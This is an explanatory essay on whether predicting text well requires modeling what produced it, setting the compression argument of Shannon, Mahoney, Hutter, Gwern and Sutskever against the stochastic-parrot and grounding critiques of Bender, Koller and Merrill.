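# Does predicting text well require understanding what produced it? The compression argument and its critics

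## Text prediction, compression and the charge of mere statistics

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given what came before. Language models are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers start with a network whose settings are random, run an enormous amount of writing through it, and repeatedly adjust the settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody programs grammar, history or arithmetic into the network, so if it has any of these after training, it has them because they helped with prediction.

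Researchers disagree about what such training can produce. Critics hold that the network learns only which words tend to occur together, which they say is not understanding and limits what the network can do. The main reply, called the compression argument, is that people, events and chains of reasoning produce text, so a system that predicts text well enough must learn to represent those causes. On this view, learning "mere statistics" does not limit what the network can do. The argument gets its name from the mathematical fact that a system that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, and vice versa.

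### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known version of the critique, though most of the paper is about other subjects, including the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to meaning. The paper calls the model a parrot for this reason, and "stochastic" because chance governs the output.

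They give both theoretical and experimental reasons. The theoretical reason is that a language pairs forms (sounds or marks) with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. Human speakers also intend to convey something and have a picture of what the listener knows, whereas nothing in the training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. The experimental reason is that models of the period, such as Google's BERT, had scored very well on tests of language understanding, but when other researchers altered the test items to remove accidental cues, they showed that the models were relying on those cues. That evidence applies to particular models and tests, so it becomes less relevant as they become outdated. The theoretical reason doesn't depend on them, and Bender (2026) still bases the case on it in lecture slides, which also recall a thought experiment about an octopus with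 access only to form.

This statistical-mimicry critique contains two inferences. The first is that a system that learned the statistics of text does not understand. The second is that it therefore cannot get beyond its data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues draw the first explicitly. Their description of a model stitching language together only implies the second, though a reader who takes the parrot metaphor literally will draw it too.

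A chess engine beats every human player, yet few people would say it understands chess as a grandmaster does, so a lack of understanding does not by itself limit performance. For the same reason, a language model's success on a new problem is evidence against the second inference but not necessarily against the first.

The charge also depends heavily on what "statistics" means. The word exactly describes older n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous few, usually five or fewer, by counting how often such sequences occur. In a present-day network, the probability of the next token can depend on thousands of earlier tokens, through whatever computation the network has learned. The network still outputs a list of probabilities, but we can infer very little from that about how it computes them.

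### How training scores a prediction

Training scores each prediction with a single number, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The score is measured in bits. A token given probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, one given 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one given 1/1,000 scores about 10. The prediction loss, which technical papers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over a text, and lower is better.

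Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The losses on these tokens are 1, 3 and 2 bits, which total 6 bits and average 2 bits per token. The losses can be added because the probabilities multiply. The model gave the whole sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/64 is 6.

Bold guessing does not pay under this rule. Let the next token report the toss of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each pays 1 bit every time. A model that puts 9/10 on heads pays 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does, which averages 1.74. No model can average less than 1 bit here, because the coin really is uncertain. That floor is the entropy of the source. In general, if q stands for the true probabilities and p for the model's,

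expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p),

where H(q) is the entropy and KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of the model's errors. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For a coin the floor is easy to compute. For English nobody knows it exactly, so a loss figure alone does not reveal how much a model still has to learn.

### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to estimate how far English text can be compressed, using a person as the predictor. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, spaces included, and told the subject the right answer after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69 percent. The misses were mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the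 most ways.

Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash in place of every letter the subject had guessed correctly. Most of the letters are missing from this "reduced text", but in principle it contains all the information in the original. An identical twin of the subject, who makes exactly the same guesses, could recover the passage by guessing each letter in turn, keeping the guess wherever there is a dash and copying the letter wherever one is given. The better the two are at guessing, the less text has to be sent.

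In a second version, the subject kept guessing until right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. The subject guessed 79 of 102 symbols on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight. Shannon used counts like these to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy of printed English. When the subject could see about 100 preceding letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

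The simpler estimates in the same paper make a useful comparison. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would cost 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is brings this to 4.03, knowing the pairs brings it to 3.32, and knowing the triples to about 3.1. More than half of the total saving therefore comes from something that tables of short letter sequences do not hold. Shannon's subject had such tables to hand, along with a dictionary, but also had a command of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Shannon calls all of this knowledge of "the statistics of the language". On that usage a fluent reader knows the statistics of English too, and the word cannot separate readers from parrots. (Nor does the experiment prove that only someone who understands English could score so well. It had no other kind of subject.)

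The computer scientist Matt Mahoney later reworked Shannon's estimate and put the entropy of written English below 1.0 or 1.1 bits per character, a level no language model had then reached. Models have since gone below it. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on news articles published a year after the model's release. It needed 0.60 bits per byte, which is roughly one character of English text. The comparison with Shannon is loose because real news has capitals and punctuation, and the model can use much more preceding text than 100 letters.

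### From probabilities to a file

If two copies of a language model replace the twins, the guessing game becomes a working method of compression, which means encoding data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but a file cannot contain a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, solves this problem by encoding the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

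Arithmetic coding works by narrowing an interval. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurs, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and continues this way to the end of the text.

A text might have two tokens, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8. The first token's interval could be the upper half of the line, from 0.5 to 1, and the second token's could run from one quarter to three eighths of the way along that half, which is from 0.625 to 0.6875. In binary, the numbers in this second interval are exactly those whose digits after the point begin 1010. So the file is 1010, which is four bits long, with 1 bit for the first token and 3 for the second. The decoder has the same model and lays out the same intervals. The number lies in the upper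 half, so the decoder writes down the first token, gets the next set of probabilities from the model, and uses them to find the second token.

Intervals seldom line up so neatly with binary digits, but the mismatch adds less than two bits to the file, however long the text is. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the string "AIXI", which it encodes in seven bits. The size of the file is therefore almost exactly the total prediction loss over the text. Training a model to lower its loss also trains it to produce smaller files, even if nobody ever uses it for compression.

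Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor. One appends each candidate continuation to the text so far, compresses the result, and gives a higher probability to the candidates that add fewer bits. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an everyday file compressor, and had it generate the right half of a photograph from the left. They set the same task to Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Neither produced a coherent picture, though Chinchilla's was much less noisy. They point out that the theory doesn't strongly guarantee good samples from good compression, because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output.

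### Whether to count the model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Li, illustrates the idea with a string of repeated "ab", a jumble of characters, and the digits 31415926535… As far as anyone can tell, the digits of pi look random in any table of frequencies, so a predictor that relies on counting always needs the full 3.32 bits per digit. Yet a few lines of code can print as many of the digits as one likes. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it serves as an ideal standard for compressors rather than a practical tool.

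A program that prints the data contains everything needed to recover them. A file that a language model has compressed does not, because the receiver must also have the model. An honest total therefore has two parts:

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model M, and L(D|M) is the number it takes to encode the data D with the model's help. Leave out the first term and cheating is easy. A "model" with the entire data set written into it brings L(D|M) down to almost nothing, and has learned nothing except that data set. With both terms in place the copied text has to be paid for under L(M), and a model earns its keep only by finding regularities that take fewer bits to state than they save. The principle of choosing the model with the smallest total is called minimum description length. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) applied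 it to grammars, adding the length of the grammar to the length of the sentences as the grammar encodes them.

The best-known measurements in this area look very different under the two ways of counting. Delétang and colleagues fed Chinchilla small greyscale patches of photographs and short clips of recorded speech, both as raw bytes. The model's training had been almost entirely on text. Even so, according to the paper's abstract, it compressed the images to 43.4 percent of their raw size and the speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for audio, 30.3. (The results table in one version of the paper has less flattering figures for Chinchilla, 48.0 and 21.0 percent, which still win.)

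Delétang and colleagues then included the model's parameters in the compressed size. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and each data set was one gigabyte, so the total was about 14,000 percent of the raw size. Greene's more recent trial had a similar result. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte for the news articles, against 2.47 for the standard compressor zstd. With its weights included, it needed about 4,801 bits per byte, while uncompressed text takes 8. The size of the weights is fixed, so they add less per byte to a larger archive, and Greene calculates that this model would overtake zstd at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text. Delétang and colleagues estimate that the largest models would need terabytes of data.

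How much the model's size matters depends on the claim. Chinchilla is an absurd way to store one gigabyte, but the compression figures that leave out its size are still some evidence of what training put into the model, because it can hardly have memorised the photographs. By contrast, a network with 3.2 million parameters that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0 percent of its original size but made the images more than twice as large. Chinchilla picked up regularities in unfamiliar material from the 2,048 bytes in front of it, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "stitching together" remembered sequences. This still falls far short of showing that the model understood a photograph, since PNG also compresses photographs.

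Prequential, or online, coding avoids sending the model at all. Sender and receiver start from identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data with its network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical for the next one. The total code length is the sum of the losses over training plus the length of the short program that does the training, and the number of parameters doesn't add to it. The code is shorter when the network learns quickly from little data. Memorization shortens it little, because the network has to predict each batch before training on it, and stored text helps only if it appears again.

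### Base models and post-training

The link between training and compression holds strictly for only one stage of a modern system's development, in which a language model is trained only to predict text. The result is called a base model. Given a question, it may well continue with three more, since lists of questions are common in text. The systems the public uses have also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into one that answers questions.

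Some post-training still looks like prediction. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions and answers and usually score only its predictions of the answers. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, for example, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, and computed the loss on the answer tokens alone. Li uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that such tuning mostly changes how a system expresses its knowledge and is a poor way to add new knowledge. Reinforcement learning departs further from prediction. The model writes an output, a grader or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, even if no human has written anything like them.

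A post-trained model still "just predicts the next token" in the sense that it produces text one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but after reinforcement learning those probabilities no longer estimate how some existing text would continue. When a chatbot proves a theorem or makes a blunder, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its training in prediction, the later rewards, or both. Base models, which most users never see, therefore provide the clearest evidence of what prediction alone can teach.

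## The case that good prediction requires a model of what produced the text

The compression argument predates language models that could hold a conversation. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed judging machines by how far they could compress English text. The familiar standard was Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's. Mahoney argued that compressing English as far as possible is harder than passing Turing's test, so a program that managed it would exceed Turing's standard.

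### Compression as a test of intelligence

The question "What are roses?" and the gap in "Roses are ___" seem to call for the same knowledge of the world, so Mahoney took prediction to need whatever conversation needs. The claim that compression is harder than conversation comes from how the two are scored. Suppose people who hear the question say "flowers" 60 percent of the time and "plants" 40 percent, and a judge who knows these odds scores each answer by how likely a person is to give it. A machine that always says "flowers" then looks more human than people do, averaging 0.74 bits per answer to their 0.97, where fewer bits means a more likely answer. But the machine can't compress people's answers, because it gives "plants" a probability of zero and so has no code for it. To compress as well as possible, a system has to get all the probabilities right.

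Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, later spelled out how such a system would converse. If it can compute the probability P of any string of text, then for a question q and a possible answer a it can work out

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q),

which is the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone. If it picks its answers with these probabilities, they will follow the same pattern as a person's, and the judge will have nothing to go on.

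In 1999, the best of the seven compressors that Mahoney tested needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above the 1.3 or less that guessing experiments with people had given for the entropy of English. Mahoney also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, swapping words, or swapping phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of the order that the swaps destroyed. This is only weak evidence that better compression draws on grammar and meaning, because moving a phrase also breaks up ordinary word sequences that a program could simply have counted.

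In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a competition. Under the present rules, entrants compress the first gigabyte of Wikipedia, the decompression program counts towards the size, and anyone who beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of €500,000. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists a record of 110.8 million bytes, about a ninth of the original, set in September 2024.

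The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains why compressing text well should require understanding it. It prints two sentences from a Wikipedia article on markup languages with twelve words missing. Someone who knows no English could match patterns and guess that "___ and ___ documents" in the second sentence repeats "HTML and XML documents" from the first. A reader of English can also fill the blank in "there are ___ types", because the text goes on to list two. A specialist can supply the technical terms. The more a reader understands, the more words one can delete without losing information. The page concludes that a program that restores text as well as a person deserves credit for the same understanding.

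The contest has done little to support this. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), accepts the theory behind the contest but finds that in 20 years it has had almost no influence on mainstream AI, and that the winning entries look more like feats of low-level programming. The contest counts the model's size against an entry, which shuts out the large networks that have driven progress.

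By 2017, the winning program for an earlier, smaller Wikipedia file needed 1.225 bits per character. That is within Shannon's range for human readers, though the comparison is rough because the file includes markup and links as well as prose. Few people would say that the program understood Wikipedia. You can't tell from the total number of bits which regularities a program found.

### Why the last bits matter most

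Gwern had discussed this problem in an earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The essay describes what a network learns as its loss falls during training. A predictor that knows nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to around 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and at about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2 bits, the network's output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits.

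The remaining gap is small, but closing it would take nearly everything we would call thinking. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit to a model's loss, on average, compared with always predicting the right pronoun. Spread over the sentence's 70 or so characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. If a story says that someone is alive and ten sentences later that the same person is dead, the mistake adds even less per character. Keeping track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream, or what dinner guests are scheming to get therefore lowers the loss only slightly, but Gwern argues that ideal prediction requires all of it.

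A network might also lower its loss by memorizing, and Gwern uses arithmetic to explain why this should eventually stop being worthwhile. Tens of thousands of memorized sums may take up no more room in a network than a general method of addition. But memorizing takes more room with every new sum in the data, while the method stays the same size. With enough data, the method becomes the simplest way to predict the sums correctly.

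Gwern calls the argument "logically impeccable" but adds that it had never been convincing. Computer scientists know of several algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and prediction could have been another. There might not have been enough text in the world, the networks might have been too small, or they might have kept learning facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind. The model was over a hundred times the size of its predecessor, its loss fell about as far as expected from earlier trends, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input.

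The small size of the last bits is also a problem for the argument. If reasoning improves the loss so little, training pushes a network towards it only weakly, and much more strongly towards better spelling and more facts. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an extreme case in which most of the abilities that matter lie in a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. An argument about ideal prediction can't show whether training gets real networks that far.

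### Sutskever's detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the case in two interviews in March 2023. The first was with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that a network that compresses the statistical correlations in text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though it may seem to learn only the correlations. His reason is that text is a "projection of the world". A shadow is also a projection, and although one shadow reveals little about an object, many shadows from different angles can be enough to work out its shape. Sutskever thinks the network learns about people, their motives and their situations in the same indirect way, and in finer detail as its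 predictions improve.

He asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the name of the criminal is… The next word is a name, and Sutskever's point is that getting better at predicting it means understanding the story better. The example works because common word sequences are so little help here. Every suspect's name fits the grammar and has appeared many times already. What separates them is the evidence, which the author has scattered through the book and mixed with false leads. (A predictor could get some of the way by knowing that authors like to pick the least likely suspect, though that is also a fact about what produced the text.)

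The novel also illustrates Gwern's problem. If a predictor gives eight suspects equal probability, it needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, while one that is nearly certain of the right name needs almost none. Over a book of half a million characters, the difference averages about six millionths of a bit per character. An ideal predictor would make even that small improvement, but the example doesn't show that a trained network will.

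Sutskever's second example is that networks trained only on text could report that red is closer to orange than to blue, although it seems obvious that one has to see to know about colours. His explanation is that visual information "slowly leaks in through text". A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs sight to make up the shortage, whereas a network can read trillions. He grants that vision teaches things that text doesn't capture, and describes the difference between the two sources as an exchange rate.

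In the other interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever accepts that prediction is statistics and asks what statistics are. To compress the statistics of human writing, he argues, a system must understand what it is about the world that gives rise to them, which includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Patel suggests that a system which learns to predict people can at best match them. Sutskever replies that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. No such person need exist. Having learned from ordinary people how their characteristics shape their behaviour, the network could extrapolate to someone with far greater mental ability. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued soon afterwards, on different grounds, that predicting human text can demand more than human ability.)

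Sutskever qualified his argument, saying that the extrapolation would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He told Huang that models' reasoning was not yet as good as their other abilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their being useful. He credited prediction with teaching models about the world, and later training with making them behave well. In a later conversation with Patel, he discussed why people generalize better than models do. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the central claim in 2026.

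### The Simons Institute talk

Later in 2023 Sutskever put the argument into mathematical form in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, "An Observation on Generalization". He began with a puzzle about unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. When data come with labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", theory guarantees that a system that fits enough of the examples will also do well on new ones of the same kind. No such guarantee covers a system that is trained to predict raw text and then proves good at some other task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

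Sutskever's solution starts with two data sets, X and Y. X might be a huge pile of unlabelled reviews and Y a small set of reviews with star ratings. We compress them separately, then join them and compress the joint file. With a good compressor, the joint file should be no larger than the two separate files combined, and smaller if X and Y have anything in common. If X shrinks to 900 megabytes on its own, Y to 10, and the two together to 904, the 6 megabytes saved measure the structure that the compressor found in both. A better compressor finds more of this shared structure. Some of it will be spelling and vocabulary, and some may be the difference between a pleased customer and an angry one.

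The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(Y|X) sets the limit on how much X can help compress Y. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can use X. No other compressor can beat this by more than roughly the length of its own code, because a program that outputs Y could include that compressor. A learner that reached this standard would have no regret, meaning that it would have got as much help from X as possible. This holds even if X is random noise, where K(Y|X) is no shorter than K(Y), because nobody could have got any help from X.

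Two obstacles stand between the standard and practice. No algorithm can compute K(Y|X), and no network can take in an internet's worth of X every time it works on Y. Kim, in *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, reconstructs the talk and gives the formula that gets round the second obstacle:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a small logarithmic term.

The shortest program for both files together is therefore about as good as a program for X followed by the best possible use of X to compress Y. So one can combine all the data and compress it together, which is what training on a large collection of text does.

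Sutskever gets around the first obstacle by replacing the shortest program with a neural network. A network's layers carry out a computation, so each setting of its parameters amounts to a small program. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters little by little during training, acts as a search through these programs for one that compresses the data well. Larger networks can represent more programs, so training them should come closer to the Kolmogorov ideal.

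Here the talk moves by analogy from the best possible predictor to a trained network. The theorems concern the shortest program, regardless of running time, as Kim points out, and they don't imply that gradient descent will find anything close to it. Kim treats gradient descent's ability to find simple programs as an assumption supported by its success in practice.

Sutskever himself also cited experimental evidence for the step. The Decoder's article *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports his example of iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI system trained to predict images one pixel at a time. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier using its internal activity became better at sorting images by what they showed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, iGPT came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time but did not match them.

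He admitted that the argument still needed a lot of hand-waving. He said one can explain how GPT models behave without mentioning compression, by supposing that they have learned which text tends to follow which. The theory also doesn't explain why networks encode what they learn in a form that such simple classifiers can read.

### The sentiment neuron

Sutskever had believed since OpenAI's early days that good compression would lead to unsupervised learning, and he thought a 2017 result, from before GPT-1, validated the idea. He told Huang that OpenAI researchers, notably Alec Radford, had trained a fairly small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Once it predicted well enough, a single neuron corresponded to the review's sentiment (whether the writer was pleased or displeased), even though the network had been trained without sentiment labels. Tracking sentiment helps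 with prediction, presumably because a displeased customer uses different words from a pleased one.

The sentiment neuron is good evidence that prediction can lead a network to encode something about the writer. But sentiment is a coarse feature, and it must be among the most useful things to know when predicting product reviews, since it affects word choice throughout. The murderer's identity affects the text of a novel far less often. The neuron makes it more plausible that networks pick up such rarer and subtler causes, but doesn't show that they do.

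### The training task and what results from it

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander addresses the critics' phrase "just a next-token predictor". Alexander thinks the common reply, that chatbots also go through post-training, concedes too much because it suggests that the underlying model really is just a predictor.

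The essay compares the training of AI systems to human evolution and learning. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, partly by producing brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting sensory input and correcting their errors. AI companies play the role of evolution by giving their systems a learning method based on predicting the next token. In both cases, learning to predict shapes machinery that can do other things. A child may learn addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but when the child later does a sum, the child is adding. Similarly, people really do mathematics even though evolution selected for reproduction.

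One of Alexander's examples comes from Anthropic, whose researchers studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Even in this literal case of next-token prediction, they found that the model counts the characters in the line, encodes the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curve to compare that count with others.

The comparison with brains depends on a theory that neuroscientists have not settled, and Alexander calls the likeness close but not exact. The main point does not depend on this comparison. We cannot tell from the training task alone what kind of mechanism the training produced. We therefore cannot infer from a model's being trained to predict tokens that it only manipulates word statistics, or that it has a world model. Alexander says only that the inside of a language model "probably" looks like a world model.

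### The argument in seven premises

Put together, these versions make a single argument:

1. What comes next in a text depends on what produced it, such as the writer's thoughts, the events described or the rules of a calculation.
2. The text so far contains evidence about those causes, and some of that evidence improves prediction beyond what common word sequences can do.
3. The best possible predictor makes full use of the evidence.
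4. Training brings a large network close to the best possible predictor, even on the rare tokens where evidence about causes makes the difference.
5. A network that gets this close does so by encoding the causes.
6. A system that encodes the causes of a text well enough, and uses them to predict it, understands the text.
7. A system that has encoded how people's abilities shape what they write can work out what someone abler than any of them would write.

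The first five premises lead to the representation claim, that good predictors come to encode features of what produced the text. Adding premise 6 gives the understanding claim. Adding premise 7 instead gives the no-ceiling claim, that learning from human text does not limit a predictor to human ability. The no-ceiling claim doesn't need premise 6, because a lack of understanding doesn't necessarily limit performance.

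The detective novel example makes premises 1 and 2 hard to deny. Premise 3 follows from how training scores predictions, since any unused evidence leaves the expected loss higher than it could be. Premise 4 moves from the ideal predictor to the trained network, and mathematics alone cannot establish it. Mahoney leaves it open, writing "That is not known" about whether the compression benchmark will lead to AI. Gwern accepts it because of GPT-3, and Sutskever supports it with the analogy between training and program search. Premise 4 is also the most likely to be true of some causes and false of others, because causes differ enormously in how much modeling them improves the loss.

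Premise 5 makes the representation claim, which low loss doesn't guarantee. A table that listed the right probabilities for every possible passage would have the lowest possible loss but contain nothing we would call a model of a murderer or a customer. Only its size rules it out, because no network could hold it and no collection of text could fill it in. The argument therefore depends on the full idea of compression, which counts the length of the model as well as its errors. It also depends on real training favouring short descriptions.

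Premise 6 is a claim about what the word "understanding" means. The Hutter Prize page and Gwern both support it with the question of what could be missing from a system that always fills in text as well as a person does. The critic then has to name what is missing.

Premise 7 is a further assumption about extrapolation. A system might model every writer in its data accurately and still be wrong about a writer unlike any of them, since its training includes no such writer. Sutskever allows for this when he says "not indefinitely," but he doesn't specify how far beyond the data the extrapolation can be trusted.

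## The objection that text alone leaves out meaning

The compression argument's second premise is that a text contains evidence about what produced it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a learner could never work out what the words mean from this evidence, because a system trained only on text has nothing to connect its words to, however much text it processes and however well it predicts. Bender used the same reasoning in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper a year later.

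### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller start from definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. People produce forms for a purpose, perhaps to inform someone, to ask for something or just to be sociable, and this purpose is the communicative intent. It concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, a bank balance or an imaginary world. Meaning is the relation between the two:

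M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.

Listeners do this partly by knowing an expression's conventional meaning, which is what it contributes every time someone uses it. They work out the rest from the situation. If a friend says that a photographer "asked me to do a Napoleon", you have to realise that this means posing with a hand inside your coat. Bender and Koller argue that text alone can teach neither conventional meanings nor intents, because the training data contain only the expressions, without the meanings or intents paired with them.

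This objection is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or intentions they are about. Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

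The octopus manages small talk, since its replies only have to be friendly and consistent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It remembers that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

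Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to, even while its replies pass for a person's. They make the separate claim that its ignorance must eventually show, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many exchanges.

The second conclusion is a prediction about performance, and it has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave eight. They argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM". In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and models now do far harder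 sums. Post-training may explain some of the improvement. Still, Bender and Koller expected failure because they thought the octopus could only memorize, and the compression argument gives a reason why a predictor would eventually do something else.

The octopus in the story is also not a very good predictor. If B would have answered the catapult message with advice about knots, an octopus that expected "Cool idea, great job!" gave the real answer a low probability and would need many bits to encode it. The octopus has only overheard two people chatting, and it could have predicted much better if the cable had carried a library's worth of messages about ropes, levers and bears. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant. Quantity does affect how useful the octopus's answers are, even if it may not affect what the octopus knows about reference.

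The first conclusion holds despite this objection. An octopus that gave every message exactly its true probability could compress the traffic on the cable as far as possible, and an identical octopus could restore every letter. But neither could pick out a coconut, and on Bender and Koller's definition, they would have encoded the text perfectly without learning what any of it means. The objection applies to the understanding claim. It is much weaker against the representation claim, because Bender and Koller allow that models pick up a "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar.

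### What assertions give away

Two narrower thought experiments don't require clever answers. In one, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. In the other, it trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no examples of them running, and is then asked what a program outputs. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous, and say they are meant to be, because the training data don't contain what the model would need.

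Code is the less convincing case, because programmers write tests into it. A file may set x = 3 and then assert that x equals 3, and programmers mostly assert things that are true. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could acquire the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. If the compression argument is right, a model can learn from the tests without being told what they are, because the asserted value follows from the code above it and a model that works out what the code does will predict that value better.

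*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) investigated how much an ideal learner could learn from assertions. The learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but has no other access to their values. It succeeds if it can assign each expression a code so that the codes are enough to determine, in any context, whether two expressions are equal.

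In some languages this is easy. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses a query to check whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", and its position in the list becomes the code for "2+6". "4+4" gets the same code, so the learner can identify the two sums as equal without any contact with numbers outside the language.

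Variables in programs and pronouns in English are harder, because their values change with the context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages whose tiny programs each print whether a number n is less than m. The number n varies from program to program, while m is a secret that stays fixed throughout a language and may be infinite. Suppose the learner tries n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the comparison is true each time. Both an infinite m and m = 1,001 fit these results, but they give different outputs once n reaches 1,001. No finite number of such results can settle whether m is infinite, because a large enough finite m would also fit them. Anyone who knew m could run all the programs, and Merrill and colleagues liken m to a cryptographic key.

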